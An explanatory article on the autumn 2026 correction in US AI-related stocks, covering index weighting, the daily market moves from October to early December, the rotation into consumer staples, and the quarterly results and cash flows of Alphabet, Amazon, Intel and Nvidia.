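# The AI stock correction of autumn 2026 and the move into consumer staples

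## What were AI stocks, and why did they move the whole market?

The AI stock correction of autumn 2026 was a broad fall in the prices of US shares whose value depends on spending on artificial intelligence (AI). These shares peaked in early October and dropped through November. On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell below its level at the start of the year, according to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Over the same weeks, shares of consumer staples companies, which sell things people buy in good times and bad, such as food, soap and cigarettes, rose relative to AI shares.

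A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Both thresholds are conventions, and analysts normally apply them to closing prices rather than to the lowest price of the day. The S&P 500, the most widely followed index of large US companies, closed at 7,819 on 6 October. From that level, a close of 7,037 or lower would be a correction, and 6,255 or lower would be a bear market.

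The term "AI stocks" usually covers chipmakers, large cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out AI computing power, and suppliers of electricity and equipment, though no official list exists. These companies belong to different industries, but investors group them together because so many of them are one another's customers.

### One company's spending is another's revenue

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, need vast amounts of computing power to train and run their models. They rent much of it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Meta uses most of the computing power it builds for its own products. The developers also rent from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialize in AI computing and usually borrow heavily to build it. Some hyperscalers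 are themselves customers of neoclouds (Bleeker, 2026, *Nebius Dives 14% and CoreWeave Falls 4% Before Rebounding*).

Hyperscalers and neoclouds then spend the money on chips, buildings, cooling equipment and power. Nvidia gets the largest share of the chip money. In *Semiquincententacles*, the J.P. Morgan strategist Michael Cembalest (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia will take about 75% of the 2026 revenue from sales of accelerators, the chips that do AI's heavy arithmetic, down from 85% in 2023 as the cloud companies design more of their own.

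Electricity suppliers are further down the chain, and a single contract can move their share prices sharply. On 6 October Constellation Energy, which owns a fleet of nuclear plants, announced that Alphabet would buy 3,590 megawatts of its power, and its shares jumped 12.3%. They had fallen 23.9% in 2026 before that day, while investors waited to hear how much nuclear power the hyperscalers wanted, according to Kiplinger's *S&P 500 Joins Nasdaq in All-Time-High Territory*.

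Much of the chain's future revenue comes from very few buyers. By the first quarter of 2026, large cloud providers had disclosed about $2 trillion of backlog (revenue under contract but not yet earned), and Cembalest estimates that commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic made up around half. OpenAI's $300 billion commitment was more than half of Oracle's backlog. Neither developer was yet generating enough cash to cover its costs and investments, so both depended on outside money. OpenAI projected doing so in 2029 or 2030 and Anthropic in 2028, dates that Cembalest calls speculative. Their sales were growing very fast, and both earned more than 40 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue, so the contracts were not unrealistic, but they committed young companies to pay sums far beyond their current income.

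Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on lasting assets, here mostly chips and data centers. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Suppose a cloud company's operations bring in $100 billion a year. If it spends $80 billion on data centers, it has $20 billion of free cash flow left for dividends, share buybacks or debt repayment. If it spends $120 billion, it has to find the extra $20 billion elsewhere.

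Accounting rules let the buyer of a chip spread the cost over the years it expects to use it, while the seller books the whole sale at once. During a building boom, the combined profits of buyers and sellers therefore exceed their combined cash flow, and a cut in orders would reduce the sellers' profits long before it much reduced the buyers' reported costs.

Owning shares in many industries gave less protection than it seemed to. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* cites a basket of 48 large companies that benefit from AI spending, including makers of chips and capital equipment, metals producers and utilities. The basket had beaten the broad market by 174 percentage points since the start of 2024. The investment firm worries that all of these companies rely, directly or indirectly, on spending by five hyperscalers.

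### How an index turns a fall in some stocks into a fall in the market

In news reports, "the market" usually means an index, which is an average of many share prices. Coverage of the autumn correction used five indexes, which differ enough that on some days some rose while others fell.

| Index | What it contains | What decides a company's weight |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | About 500 large US companies from every industry | Market value |
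| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large, established US companies | The price of one share |
| Nasdaq Composite | Nearly every company with a listing on the Nasdaq exchange, several thousand in all | Market value |
| Nasdaq-100 | The 100 largest Nasdaq companies outside finance | Market value, with limits on the largest |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | 30 of the largest chip companies with US listings | Market value, with limits on the largest |

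Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The Dow weights companies by share price instead, so a company with a $500 share counts ten times as much as one with a $50 share, however large either company is. The Dow also holds fewer of the big AI companies, and it had already diverged from the other indexes before the peak. On 6 October the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite both closed at records, while the Dow stood just over 5% below its own record of 5 August, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

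In an index that uses market value, each company's price change counts in proportion to its size. The best published figure for the weight of AI stocks that autumn comes from the market analyst Jim Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*. On 11 October he put 41 AI-related companies at 48.68% of the S&P 500's value and all the others at 51.32%. Now suppose that the AI stocks fall 10% and everything else rises 4%:

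0.4868 × (−10%) + 0.5132 × (+4%) ≈ −2.8%

The index drops 2.8% on a day when more than nine in ten of its companies gain. Those companies would have to rise about 9.5% for the index to stay flat. If every company counted equally, the same price changes would raise the index by about 2.9%.

Bianco's figure of 49% depends on which companies he counts. His list, drawn from Cembalest's work at J.P. Morgan, has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. It includes the full value of companies like Amazon, which also runs a large retail business, so a stricter analyst would arrive at a lower figure. Bianco also compares the share with those of past booms and finds that only nineteenth-century railroads reached a higher one. That comparison deserves some caution, because he replaced the AI companies in a Bank of America chart with his own broader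 selection.

Counting the ten largest companies avoids having to define AI. They made up 41% of the S&P 500's value in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), up from 17% in 2015. Chase's *Economic outlook* puts their share at about 38% in July, some 10 percentage points above that of the dot-com era's leaders. Concentration alone is no sign of trouble, since among the national stock markets Cembalest compares, only Japan's and India's are less concentrated than the US market. The US concentration is more worrying because so many of the largest companies were benefiting from, or paying for, the same wave of construction.

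Bianco also found that the correlation between the AI group and the rest of the index, calculated over rolling six-month periods, had turned slightly negative over the past year. When one half rose, the other had tended, weakly, to fall. Investors were already treating the two as alternatives before the correction began.

### The boom up to the start of October 2026

Most accounts date the AI boom from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few years, the combined market value of four hyperscalers and the chip companies they rely on rose from $3 trillion to $18 trillion, according to Cembalest's *Smothering Heights* (2026). By June 2026, he attributed 65% to 80% of the S&P 500's returns, profits and capital spending since ChatGPT's launch to 42 AI-related companies. The index rose about 16% in 2025, and seven AI-oriented stocks accounted for more than half of that gain, according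 to an RBC Wealth Management estimate in EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026).

Most of the gains of 2026 came in a rally that began after March. Julian Emanuel, a strategist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told clients it "feels like 1999", with friends, doctors and Uber drivers talking about technology shares. By the start of October, a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 had gained 22% for the year and one tracking the S&P 500 had gained 12.9%, according to *Is the AI Bull Market About to Crash?* (Duprey, 2026). On 6 October, the combined value of the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) passed $25 trillion for the first time. Nvidia alone was worth close to $6 trillion.

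Whether these prices were high depends on the measure. The usual one is the forward earnings multiple, which is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. John Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, calculated a multiple of 23.1 for the S&P 500 on 29 October 2025, a five-year high, by dividing the index level of 6,890.59 by expected profit of $298.56. The multiple was 22.0 at the end of that year, according to FactSet. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) shows that it had fallen to 19.5 by 4 September 2026, between its ten-year average of 19.0 and its five-year average of 19.8.

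The S&P 500 had become cheaper relative to expected profits even as it rose. On 21 October, Yardeni Research calculated that the index had gained 13.3% since January while expected profits had gained 31% (EconoTimes, *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls*, 2026). The ratio of price to expected profits had therefore fallen by 13.5% (1.133 / 1.31 = 0.865). After the first weeks of selling, it had fallen further, to 17.7 on 5 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026).

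This differs from the usual picture of a bubble, in which prices rise faster than profits. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because the multiple depends on profit forecasts that assumed the building boom would continue. For the third quarter, analysts expected S&P 500 profits to be 30.6% higher than a year earlier and technology profits 66.5% higher. (They expected energy profits to grow even faster, because the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices sharply.) If hyperscalers cut their orders, expected profits would shrink, and the market would turn out to have been much more expensive than 19.5 times earnings.

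Other measures already looked unusually high by the summer. In June Cembalest noted that the chip index had risen further above its average over the previous 200 days than at any time since the dot-com boom. He also pointed to leveraged funds, which promise two or three times the daily return of a stock or index. To do this, their managers must buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall, which makes each move larger. The market impact of these funds in chip stocks had grown fivefold since early 2024.

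In mid-August rising interest rates interrupted the climb and led investors to sell technology shares. On 19 August, the second day of the selling, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that nine large technology companies had roughly $3 trillion of commitments, mostly for AI, that did not appear on their balance sheets. Nebius fell about 14% that morning but had recovered half of the loss by lunchtime. In September oil closed above $100 a barrel and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates. The S&P 500 stayed below its August high all month.

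It set a new record on 6 October, but fewer stocks were driving the gains. "The breadth of the rally has narrowed," wrote Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the Swiss bank UBS, in a note quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), although she remained strongly confident in AI's growth. The Nasdaq Composite also closed at a record that day, while 61 of its members reached one-year highs and 182 fell to one-year lows.

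## What happened between the October record and early December?

Between its record on 6 October and its lowest close on 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 18.1%, from 27,600 to 22,618. The S&P 500 fell 11.6%. Both indexes had recovered part of the loss by 4 December, when the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 and the S&P 500 at 7,297. More than half of the Nasdaq's 4,982-point decline came on its two worst days, 5 and 20 November, when it lost a total of 2,683 points.

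Most of the closing levels below come from the daily market reports of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The rest are calculated from the next session's close and that session's change.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Dow | Main news of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct | 7,819 | 27,600 | 51,521 | Strong demand for AI chips; bond yields ease |
| 4 Nov | 7,689 | 25,737 | 53,356 | Broad rally after the election; chip stocks fall |
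| 5 Nov | 7,354 | 24,315 | 51,523 | Fear that Democrats will slow data center construction |
| 11 Nov | 7,619 | 25,466 | 52,486 | Last close before the losing streak |
| 12 Nov | 7,592 | 25,366 | 52,297 | Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| 13 Nov | 7,562 | 25,136 | 52,348 | Technology falls; staples and energy rise |
| 16 Nov | 7,417 | 24,510 | 51,608 | Investors sell AI stocks on the eve of Nvidia's results |
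| 17 Nov | 7,341 | 24,328 | 50,759 | Software and several large Dow companies fall |
| 18 Nov | 7,324 | 24,430 | 50,198 | Federal Reserve minutes point to a December rate rise |
| 19 Nov | 7,176 | 23,879 | 49,097 | Rate worries; Anthropic's listing fails to lift AI stocks |
| 20 Nov | 6,910 | 22,618 | 48,147 | Reports that regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting |
| 24 Nov | 7,201 | 23,734 | 50,019 | AI stocks give back part of the previous day's rally |
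| 30 Nov | 7,345 | 24,479 | 50,824 | A gain to end a losing month |
| 1 Dec | 7,404 | 24,800 | 50,935 | AI stocks extend their recovery |
| 4 Dec | 7,297 | 24,187 | 50,761 | Nvidia's late filing; weak OpenAI sales |

### AI stocks fell first

According to Xinhua, investors bought shares on 6 October because Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply, and because yields on US government bonds slipped from their highest levels in decades. The Nasdaq-100 also closed at a record 31,224 that day, according to *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), a German market report from dpa-AFX. From that record, a close of 28,102 or lower would count as a correction in the index, and one of 24,980 or lower as a bear market.

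The broad market barely moved for about two weeks. The S&P 500 was still within about 1% of its record on 21 October, according to Yardeni Research. Selling was heavier on 22, 29 and 30 October. Investors had begun to doubt that the money going into AI would earn an adequate return, and higher interest rates had made it harder for neoclouds to raise funds. Shortly after the market opened on 30 October, Intel's shares were down more than 25%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports five falls of more than 500 points in the Nasdaq Composite from mid-October, the fifth on 5 November.

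*Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100 entered a correction on Monday 2 November, the day before the midterm elections. It was the first of the broad indexes to do so. The Nasdaq Composite was still above its correction threshold of 24,840.

On 4 November, the day after the vote, the Dow gained more than 1,500 points, or about 3%, while chip stocks fell and the neocloud CoreWeave lost roughly a tenth of its value. Accounts of the day differ because they describe different parts of the market. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) says that shares rallied, while Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes a broad technology selloff. "Broad" is probably too strong, since Reuters adds that the hyperscalers defied the selloff.

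By that evening the Dow was 3.6% higher than on 6 October, while the S&P 500 was 1.7% below its record and the Nasdaq was 6.8% below its own. So someone who owned no technology shares might well have made money in the first four weeks.

### The panic of 5 November

The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the S&P 500 4.4% and the Dow 3.4% as the selling reached all 11 sectors of the S&P 500, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, would restrict the building of data centers. "This is a true panic," said Jay Hatfield, chief executive of the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, who blamed it entirely on chip stocks and a possible slowdown in AI.

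Suppliers to data centers lost the most. The chip index fell 12.25%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026). SanDisk, which makes memory chips, fell 22%, and AMD and Micron each fell about 17%. Amazon and Alphabet, which buy such equipment, lost only 2.2% each. That pattern fits the explanation investors gave, because chipmakers lose their sales if construction stops, while the buyers at least keep the cash they had planned to spend.

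Nvidia fell 9.2%, losing $447 billion in market value. That implies it was worth about $4.9 trillion the evening before, down from close to $6 trillion on 6 October. It had therefore already lost nearly a fifth of its value when the election panic began.

Published numbers for 5 November vary, mostly because reporters filed at different hours. Almazora reported the chip index down nearly 10%, Reuters reported it down as much as 11.2% a little later, and the index closed lower still. Estimates of the losses also cover different groups of companies. The Straits Times puts the day's loss at $2.5 trillion and 金融界 puts it at about $2.3 trillion, both for the Nasdaq-100. Oreskovic's figure of more than $3 trillion is a midday estimate for the whole Nasdaq.

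The "biggest selloff since Covid" in Oreskovic's headline is true of the chip index, which had its worst day since March 2020. For the S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the Dow, it was the worst day since April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The VIX, which measures how much options traders expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next 30 days, rose 70% to 28.18. This was its largest one-day rise since December 2024, though it had closed above that level as recently as March.

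The Nasdaq Composite, at 24,315, was 11.9% below its record and had entered a correction. The S&P 500 was 5.9% below its record, short of a correction. The Dow had lost all of its post-election gain and closed less than two points above its level of 6 October.

### Seven losing days for the S&P 500

The Nasdaq rose 4.7% over the following four sessions, though many analysts had expected more selling the next morning. By 11 November the S&P 500 was 2.6% below its record. The decline that took it into a correction began on 12 November.

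On 12 November Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned with immediate effect. Its shares fell as much as 14% at the open but closed only 4.3% lower, and AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5% as investors looked for rivals that might benefit, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 fell only 0.35%. On 13 November technology shares slipped again, while staples led the gains and the Dow rose.

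Stocks fell much more on Monday 16 November, the day before Nvidia was due to report its results. The Nasdaq lost 2.5%, and Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each dropped more than 6%. Consumer staples and utilities were the only sectors to rise, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

Over the next three days the selling had less to do with AI than the headlines suggested. Between the closes of 16 and 19 November the Dow fell 4.9%, while the Nasdaq, which has far more technology in it, fell 2.6%. On 17 November Nvidia fell only 0.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reports larger losses at software companies such as Salesforce, which fell 9.5%, and at Nike, IBM and the health insurer UnitedHealth. On 18 November the Nasdaq rose 0.4% while the Dow fell 1.1%. Nvidia's results had beaten forecasts,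 but its early gain faded, and the minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting strengthened expectations of another interest rate rise.

News agencies disagreed about the cause of the 2% drop on 19 November, when the Dow closed below 50,000 for the first time since early June. The Associated Press account, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), cites worries that the AI boom may be over. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) puts more weight on interest rates. The breadth of the losses favors Xinhua's reading. More than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell, with the largest losses in health care and consumer discretionary companies, which sell things people can put off buying. But AI played some part, since AMD lost 7.7% and Nvidia 3.3%.

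AI stocks led the selling again on Friday 20 November. Nvidia fell 14.0% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining its accounting. Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. The S&P 500's technology sector lost 7.1%, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%.

For much of the day the losses stayed within technology. Just before 1 p.m., technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that money was "leaving tech, not the market", noting that the Dow and a version of the S&P 500 that counts every company equally were both up (quoted in Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). But by the close the Dow had fallen 1.9% and ten of the 11 sectors were lower, with only consumer staples rising, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

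The S&P 500 lost 3.7% and closed at 6,910, below 7,037, the threshold for a correction. (Lichtenberg gives 3.59% and 6,918, early figures published within an hour of the close.) The Associated Press reported that it was the index's first correction since March 2025. The Dow entered a correction the same day, measured from its August record. Nearly all of the year's gains were gone. The Dow was 84 points above where it had started 2026, the S&P 500 was up 0.9%, and the Nasdaq was down 2.7%.

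The Nasdaq-100 briefly fell below its bear-market line on 20 November. The Nasdaq Composite never closed below its own line of 22,080, though a further fall of 2.4% would have taken it there. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* that Nvidia was about 48% below its 6 October high, which is consistent with Xinhua's less precise "more than 40 percent". 이 also reports that the chip index fell 10.7% on the day and the VIX closed at 35.89, its highest close since April 2025.

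Of the three indexes, only the S&P 500 fell on all seven trading days from 12 to 20 November. It was the index's longest losing streak since February 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but it lost about 1% or less on four of those days, so the weekly figures are a better guide to the size of the fall. In the week to Friday 20 November, the S&P 500 lost 8.6%, the Nasdaq 10.0% and the Dow 8.0%. It was the worst week for all three since early April 2025.

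### The rebound, and the drop of 4 December

On Monday 23 November Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang as chief executive, and AI stocks rallied. They fell again on Tuesday, but the Nasdaq still ended that day 4.9% above the previous Friday's close.

On Wednesday 25 November, the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2%, close to the previous Friday's loss, but finished only 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), so a figure from the middle of that day can mislead. Stocks jumped again on Friday, after the Thanksgiving holiday, completing Wall Street's best week in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The week before had been its worst in more than 18 months. Stocks still fell over November as a whole.

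The chip index fell more than 10% in October and again in November, losing about a quarter of its value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St. The two-month loss is measured from the end of September, so the loss from the index's high was at least as large.

In early December, money moved back and forth between AI stocks and the rest of the market. On 1 December, AMD rose 8.4%, Nvidia rose 2.7% and the Nasdaq gained 1.3%, while health care and consumer staples each fell by more than 1%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Lango now thought sellers were "running out of ammunition". The next day, health care was the best-performing sector and Nvidia lost more than 3%, as US lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. The Dow rose, extending its longest winning streak since May 2025, while the Nasdaq fell, according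 to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

On 3 December senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, but the indexes barely moved. Stocks fell on Friday 4 December, when the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia was likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%. *The Wall Street Journal* had also reported that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal targets, and Oracle, which relies heavily on OpenAI's business, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. The Nasdaq lost 2.4% and the S&P 500 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

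A weak jobs report came out the same morning, but it probably caused little of the fall. The US economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, and traders responded by betting on fewer rate rises in 2027, which normally helps share prices. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that an hour before the close, more companies in the S&P 500 were up than down, even though the index had fallen 1.5%. On 19 November, when the index lost a similar amount, more than nine in ten were down.

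The Nasdaq's close of 24,187 was only 0.5% below its close of 24,315 on 5 November. In the month between, it had risen to 25,466, fallen 11% in seven sessions and climbed almost 10% in the next six. Nearly all of its net loss since 6 October had therefore occurred by 5 November, before Huang resigned and before the reports about Nvidia's accounting. Later bad news caused large swings, but prices had largely recovered from them by early December.

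The S&P 500 was also close to its 5 November level. It was 6.7% below its record, back above the 10% threshold for a correction. The Nasdaq was still 12.4% below its record, though on 1 December it had closed within 40 points of its own correction threshold.

### Markets in Asia and Europe

Many of the companies that make chips and electronics for the AI industry are listed in Asia, and markets there fell at least as sharply as the American ones. On 20 November Taiwan's main index lost 5.65%, ending its worst week since October 1997, and Japan's Nikkei and South Korea's Kospi each lost about 5%, according to Lichtenberg. Trading in Asia ends before New York opens, so these losses followed the American fall of 19 November and came before Nvidia's 14% drop.

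Japan's Nikkei and South Korea's Kospi had both risen more than 20% in 2026 by early November, so they had large gains to lose. On 4 December SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor with a large stake in OpenAI, was up 15% in early trading but closed down 7% after the report on OpenAI's revenue. Asian indexes had the sharpest losses in the world that day, which the Associated Press attributes to their heavier emphasis on AI.

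## Did the AI companies' own results justify the selling?

The results only partly justified the selling. Those published from late October onward gave investors good reason to worry about cash and about how much of the industry's future income depends on OpenAI, but much less evidence that demand for AI was falling. In the latest quarter, Google's cloud revenue and Nvidia's total revenue were both about twice what they had been a year earlier.

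The worry about OpenAI began on 8 October, two days after the market's peak, when AI stocks fell on a report that the company's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The worry about cash grew when Alphabet published its results on Wednesday 28 October and Amazon and Intel published theirs the next day.

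### Alphabet and Amazon earned more and still ran short of cash

The table covers July to September, except where it gives another period. Alphabet's figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Amazon's figures come mainly from its earnings release (Amazon, 2026). Its capital spending and plans for 2027 come from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), an account of its call with investors.

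| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion, up 25% | $201.9 billion, up 12% |
| Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion, up 103% | $46.0 billion, up 39% |
| Operating profit | $40.6 billion, up 30% | $28.1 billion, up 61% |
| Net profit | $26.5 billion, down 24% | $20.7 billion, down 2% |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
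| Spending plans | Another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 | About $220 billion in 2026 and "significantly" more in 2027 |

The two free cash flow figures cover different periods, so Amazon's shortfall is not nearly five times as bad as Alphabet's.

Net profit fell at Alphabet and Amazon because of their investments in other businesses. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier. That $19.4 billion swing before tax is more than twice the fall in its net profit. Amazon's result a year earlier had included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic. Operating profit, which excludes such gains and losses, rose strongly at both companies.

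Alphabet's shares fell sharply on 29 October after its revenue missed analysts' forecasts, according to ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) attributes the miss to search. Revenue from search and related advertising grew 12%, which would be a good result for most companies of that size. But paid clicks rose only 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Since the nine months include the weak third quarter, clicks must have grown by around 12% or 13% in the first half. Each click also cost advertisers 4% more, and the two increases together account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12).

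Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Growth in clicks on ads, however, was slowing. One possible reason is that Google's AI answers satisfy people before they reach an ad, although it's impossible to tell from these totals. That would matter a great deal, because advertising pays for much of Alphabet's construction. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, still brings in three quarters of the company's revenue.

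At Amazon, too, part of the disappointment had nothing to do with AI. Its sales and its outlook for the holiday season both fell short of forecasts. Amazon pointed out that it had moved Prime Day, its annual sale, from the third quarter to the second in most large countries. Without that change, sales would have grown about 16% instead of 12%. But analysts had known about the new date for months, so it does little to explain why sales missed their forecasts.

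Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading as investors looked at its core business and worried about how much cash it was using, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In July, the company had already raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion; it had spent $128 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and said customers were "gobbling it up."

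Alphabet's cash position will probably get worse before it gets better. In the third quarter its operations brought in about $42 billion and it spent $51.4 billion, a record (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). If it spends $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and its operations bring in the same amount, the shortfall will be $21–31 billion. It may be smaller, because the holiday season usually helps advertising. Alphabet is in no danger of running out of money. It raised $41 billion in the third quarter by selling shares and bonds, more than four times that quarter's shortfall. But for years it had used its spare cash to buy back its own shares, and many investors had owned the stock partly for that reason.

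### Why free cash flow can turn negative while profit rises

Buying a chip lowers a company's free cash flow by the full price at once, but lowers its profit gradually over the chip's expected life. If a company buys $50 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its free cash flow falls by $50 billion immediately, while its reported profit is only $10 billion a year lower. Accountants call this yearly cost depreciation.

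The next table shows an imaginary cloud company that buys $50 billion of chips in its first year, $80 billion in its second and none in its third. The company pays no tax and owns no other equipment. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Cash from operations | Chips bought | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | −20 | 26 | 34 |
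| 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 26 | 34 |

In the second year profit rises by $4 billion while the cash shortfall doubles. In the third year the company stops buying chips, and its free cash flow rises to $60 billion with no change in profit. The chipmaker that supplied it loses $80 billion of sales.

Amazon's accounts show the same pattern. In the 12 months to September, its operations brought in $37.6 billion more cash than in the previous 12 months, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Free cash flow therefore fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. In the same report, Amazon announced its highest operating margin ever.

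So a company with negative free cash flow may still be making money on AI, but its current profits include only a small part of the cost of the chips it has just bought. If the imaginary company kept buying $50 billion of chips every year, its depreciation would reach $50 billion a year by the fifth year, and its income would have to grow to keep profit steady. Profit also depends on how long the chips stay useful. If the first batch lasted three years instead of five, first-year depreciation would be $16.7 billion, and profit would be $23.3 billion instead of $30 billion.

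A rough calculation suggests that Amazon's spending is earning something, though perhaps not yet enough. Operating profit at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was $6.4 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $26 billion at a yearly rate. Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment over the last 12 months, so the extra profit is around 12% of one year's spending. This figure could understate the return, because many of the chips and buildings are not yet in use and some of the money went to warehouses, robots and satellites. It could also overstate the return, because earlier spending produced some of the extra profit and most of the depreciation is still to come. Investors could therefore use the same accounts to argue that the return was too low or that it was promising.

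A hyperscaler can restore its cash flow by ordering less, as the imaginary company did, but its contracts limit how quickly it can do so. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, equal to about two years of its revenue at the current rate.

### Intel's problem was the personal computer

Intel's shares fell nearly 30% on Friday 30 October, their worst day in 52 years, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). The details of Intel's report point to a cause other than that week's bad news about AI stocks.

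Intel had just beaten profit forecasts for the third quarter, with revenue up 21%, but its outlook alarmed investors. It expected fourth-quarter sales of $15–16 billion and a profit of 25 cents a share, while analysts had expected $17 billion on average and 43 cents, according to 凤凰网's *内存涨价、工厂爆炸，英特尔业绩不及预期股价暴跌23%* (2026). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, blamed a severe shortage of memory chips. Makers of laptops and desktops could not get enough memory, and its price had soared. EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026) reports that research firms estimated that worldwide PC shipments had fallen by between 21% and 22.4%. Intel expected the PC market to shrink by 12% in 2026 and by another 10% in 2027, leaving it about a fifth smaller than in 2025.

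Strong AI demand helped cause the memory shortage, which was part of Intel's trouble. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and the few companies that make it have been shifting production to data center customers, who pay more. This makes personal computers more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and Intel sells fewer processors.

Intel's data center business supports that reading. Its revenue rose nearly 80% from a year earlier, to $7.3 billion, even though Intel could not fill all its data center orders. Tan said the business would have done even better without shortages of some materials and a stoppage at a factory in Israel. A fatal explosion there was expected to cost the company about $600 million in revenue over two quarters. Even if all of that loss fell in the fourth quarter, it would explain less than half of the gap between Intel's forecast and the analysts'. Intel was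 increasing its spending on equipment to raise output.

The forecast therefore gave investors a good reason to sell Intel, and perhaps computer makers, but a weak one to sell Nvidia. It did contain one warning for the AI industry, because expensive memory also raises the price of AI servers, so hyperscalers get less computing power per dollar of capital spending.

### Nvidia fell 14% three days after strong results

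By 11 November, before Nvidia reported its results, its stock had just had its worst five days since 2022. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists three causes: a board investigation into Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation figures. Huang resigned on 12 November.

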